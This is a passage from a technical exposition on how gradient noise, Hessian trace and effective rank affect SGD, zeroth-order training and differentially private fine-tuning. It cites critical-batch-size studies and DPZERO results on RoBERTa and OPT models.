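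Alignment with the Hessian makes each unit of gradient noise more harmful, but SGD has much less noise than MeZO. Even with the worst alignment, tr(HΣ) is at most the sharpness times the average squared length of a single-example gradient. That length depends on the data and the network and needn't grow with the number of parameters, d. MeZO's noise does grow with d, so MeZO avoids a slowdown by a factor of d only if most Hessian eigenvalues are near zero, while SGD avoids it whatever the eigenvalues are.

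### The critical batch size

If the learning rate is the best one for each batch size, the formula implies that a step makes 1/(1 + S/B) times as much progress as a step without noise, where

S = tr(HΣ) / gᵀHg

McCandlish and colleagues call S the noise scale. Doubling the batch size nearly halves the number of training steps when the batch is much smaller than S, but mostly wastes computation when it is much larger. The turning point is called the critical batch size.

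They mostly measured a simplified version, tr(Σ)/‖g‖², which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. It predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude, from 20 images for a small image model to more than 10 million observations for a system that plays the video game Dota 2. The simplified version assumes the highest possible effective rank, but it can work this well because the curvature roughly cancels out of the full formula when the gradient and the noise lie in the same directions. The simplified version is less reliable for language models. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites direct measurements by Merrill and colleagues in which it was too low by orders of magnitude.

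McCandlish and colleagues expected model size to have little effect at a given loss, since the parameter count cancels from S. Hanlin Zhang, Morwani and colleagues tested this on Adam-trained language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024). They defined the critical batch size as the point at which training needs 20% more steps than perfect scaling would allow. With the amount of data fixed, the critical batch size grew as the 0.087th power of model size, or by about 26% for a 14-fold increase in parameters. It grew much faster with the amount of training data. The noise in backpropagated gradients therefore doesn't become a bigger obstacle as models grow, but this would be true of SGD with or without a low effective rank.

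Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) give more direct evidence about the sharp directions in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*. Partway through pre-training a language model with Muon, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight matrix, they raised the batch size from 128,000 tokens to 2 million and the learning rate by the square root of that factor. The loss was then higher than in a run that kept the small batches. Using small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions closed 35% to 59.5% of the gap over the next 8% of training. The same change in 768 random directions altered the gap by at most 3%. Their explanation is that the best learning rate rises faster with batch size in directions where curvature is high relative to noise, so no single adjustment suits all directions. A few sharp directions can therefore cause much of the difficulty in ordinary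 training, although counting them doesn't give the effective rank.

### An indirect role for effective rank in SGD

The one-step formula leaves out noise that builds up over many steps. Guodong Zhang, Lala Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, analysed this build-up on quadratic losses. With a fixed learning rate, the loss along eigenvector i stops falling at

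ηcᵢ / (2B(2 − ηλᵢ))

where cᵢ is the variance of the single-example noise in that direction. They set this noise equal to the curvature, so that cᵢ = λᵢ. If the learning rate is 1 divided by the sharpness, the total floor then lies between r/(4B) and r/(2B), where r is the effective rank. The batch size needed to reach a given loss at this learning rate is therefore roughly proportional to the effective rank.

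The main example has 10,000 parameters and eigenvalues of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which gives an effective rank of about 10. With batch size B, the loss floor is about 2.8/B, so reaching the target loss of 0.01 at this learning rate takes a batch of at least 280. If all the eigenvalues were 1, the floor would be 5,000/B and the minimum batch size 500,000. A low effective rank would therefore greatly reduce the computation per step in this model, although lowering the learning rate is an alternative to using a larger batch.

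The result requires the noise to match the Hessian in both size and direction. Guodong Zhang and colleagues found a close match in a convolutional network and a moderate one in a transformer. If the network fits every example, as in Xinyan Li and colleagues' easy task, the noise shrinks towards zero and the floor vanishes regardless of the effective rank.

In the same model, speeding up the flat directions magnifies their noise. Dividing each direction's update by its curvature would solve the earlier three-curvature example in one step, but in the 10,000-parameter example it would raise the floor at full step size from 2.8/B to 5,000/B. Larger batches offset this. In experiments on real networks, K-FAC, an optimiser that approximates this division, kept benefiting from larger batches well beyond the batch size at which SGD with momentum stopped benefiting. Adam, which rescales updates more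 crudely, stopped benefiting at a batch size between the two.

### Noise added for privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model, with a smaller ε meaning a stricter limit. In differentially private SGD, the trainer clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds independent noise of the same size to every parameter. If this noise has standard deviation σ and the learning rate is η, it adds ½η²σ² tr(H) to the expected loss at each step. The increase depends on the trace even though backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, because the added noise is equally large in every direction, regardless of how the data vary.

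For differentially private training on convex losses, worst-case theory that ignores curvature gives an error proportional to √d/(nε), where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of training examples and ε is the privacy budget. This implies that private training should get worse as models grow, yet large pretrained models fine-tune well under privacy constraints. *Dimension Independent Generalization of DP-SGD for Overparameterized Smooth Convex Optimization* (2022) derives a bound for convex losses in which the Hessian's trace replaces d. This bound improves on earlier ones based on the exact rank, which can be as large as n even when the trace is small.

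Xuechen Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, use a condition on gradients instead of curvature. A loss is restricted Lipschitz continuous with coefficients G₀, G₁, G₂ and so on if, for every k, some fixed k-dimensional subspace contains all but a remainder of the gradient, and the length of that remainder never exceeds G_k at any setting of the parameters. G₀ is the limit on the length of the whole gradient. If G_k falls at least as fast as G₀k^(−c) for some c above ½, the error of private SGD on a convex loss is at most proportional to

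G₀D × (√log(1/δ) / (εn))^(2c/(1 + 2c))

where D is the distance to the solution and δ is a small probability with which the privacy guarantee may fail. For 10,000 examples, ε = 2, δ = one millionth and c = 1, this is about 0.003 × G₀D for a model of any size, ignoring constants. The worst-case bound gives 0.19 × G₀D for a million parameters and 5.9 × G₀D for a billion, which guarantees nothing, because no starting point at distance D has an error above G₀D.

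The proof has to account for drift outside the main subspace. The gradient is small there, but noise moves the parameters a distance proportional to √d, so the product of gradient and distance can be large. Xuechen Li and colleagues divide the remaining space into layers, each with twice as many dimensions as the one before. Little noise builds up in the first layers because they have few dimensions, and the gradient in the last layers is too small to matter.

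The error in the theorem does not depend on the number of parameters d, but the number of steps is proportional to n² + d(log d)². Ignoring constants, the theorem would require more than a billion steps for 7 million parameters.

To see whether language models resemble this case, they privately fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a compact version of RoBERTa, to classify film reviews. They trained about 7 million of its parameters for 2,000 steps with ε = 8, recorded the gradient at each step before adding noise, and computed the principal components, the directions that account for most of the gradients. They then repeated the training, projecting the gradient onto the top 10, 20 or 100 components but still adding noise to every parameter. With 100 components, accuracy matched the original private run at about 90%, compared with 92% without privacy.

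This shows that 100 well-chosen directions contain enough of the gradient for the task but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't establish the theorem's condition. G_k limits the combined length of everything outside the top k components, so the decay they found in the strength of individual components, about k^(−0.6), doesn't imply a c just above ½. If that trend continued through all 2,000 components, the top 100 would leave out about 20% of the squared gradient, and for a longer list the length of the remainder would shrink only as k^(−0.1). They also didn't measure the Hessian, so the experiment gives no value for its trace.

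### Private training without backpropagation

Zeroth-order training under privacy constraints involves both kinds of evenly spread noise. Liang Zhang and colleagues first analysed the obvious combination, replacing each example's gradient in private training with a zeroth-order estimate. Each estimate is a slope multiplied by a random vector u of length √d. If no example's gradient is longer than L, the slope can reach L√d and the estimate's length can reach Ld. To guarantee that no estimate is clipped, the clipping threshold must be at least Ld, and privacy then requires noise proportional to Ld in every parameter. Low effective rank r makes this noise less harmful, but the error bound on the squared length of the gradient is still proportional to d√r.

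Their method, DPZERO, uses the fact that u is the same for every example and has nothing to do with the data, so it can be public. Only the average slope has to stay private, and that is a single number. DPZERO clips the slopes, adds noise to their average and then multiplies by u. The second improvement comes from the clipping threshold. As with MeZO's longest possible step, a slope of L√d almost never occurs, and a threshold of L times a logarithmic factor is nearly always enough. The table leaves out n, ε and constants:

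| Method | Clipping threshold | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in every parameter | Ld | d√r |
| Noise in the slope only | L√d | √(dr) |
| Noise in the slope, lower threshold (DPZERO) | L × a logarithmic factor | √r × log d |
| Private gradient descent with backpropagation | L | √r |

Both changes are needed, and so is low effective rank, because multiplying the noisy slope by u still spreads its noise over all the parameters. When r = d, DPZERO's bound grows as √d × log d.

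In tests on RoBERTa with 355 million parameters and 512 examples per class, privacy cost DPZERO less accuracy than it cost backpropagation with AdamW:

| Method | SST-2 | TREC | Memory (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeZO, not private | 92.5% | 88.9% | 2.6 GB |
| DPZERO, ε = 2 | 91.8% | 82.0% | 2.6 GB |
| AdamW, not private | 93.1% | 95.9% | 15.4 GB |
| AdamW, private, ε = 2 | 90.5% | 85.0% | 16.7 GB |

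DPZERO ran for 10,000 steps and private AdamW for 1,000. The theory predicts that the ratio of steps needed is proportional to r, but, as with MeZO, the step counts were fixed in advance, so their ratio doesn't give an estimate of r.

Results on OPT models don't settle whether the drop in accuracy from privacy depends on model size. At ε = 2, privacy lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 1.4 points for the model with 1.3 billion parameters and by 2.4 points for the one with 6.7 billion. On BoolQ the drops were 1.6 and 3.7 points. A drop proportional to √d would grow by a factor of 2.3 between these sizes, close to the observed growth. But the standard errors are as large as 2.3 points, so a constant drop would fit as well.

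### Where the trace enters

In all these methods, noise with covariance matrix C adds ½η² tr(HC) to the expected loss at each step. Exact gradient descent has no noise. In SGD, the data limit the total noise, so the parameter count needn't matter even if the loss curves equally in every direction. MeZO and the private methods have noise of the same size in every parameter, so C is a multiple of the identity matrix and the added loss is a multiple of tr(H). In general, effective rank matters when noise is spread over all the parameters, because the total noise then grows with the parameter count d, and the added loss stays small only if the loss is nearly flat in most directions.

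The rule applies to limited training runs because, as with ES, the amount by which noise of equal size in all directions raises the loss in the long run depends on the exact rank. Private fine-tuning has an extra reason to stop early, since the noise per step needed for a given ε grows with the square root of the number of steps.
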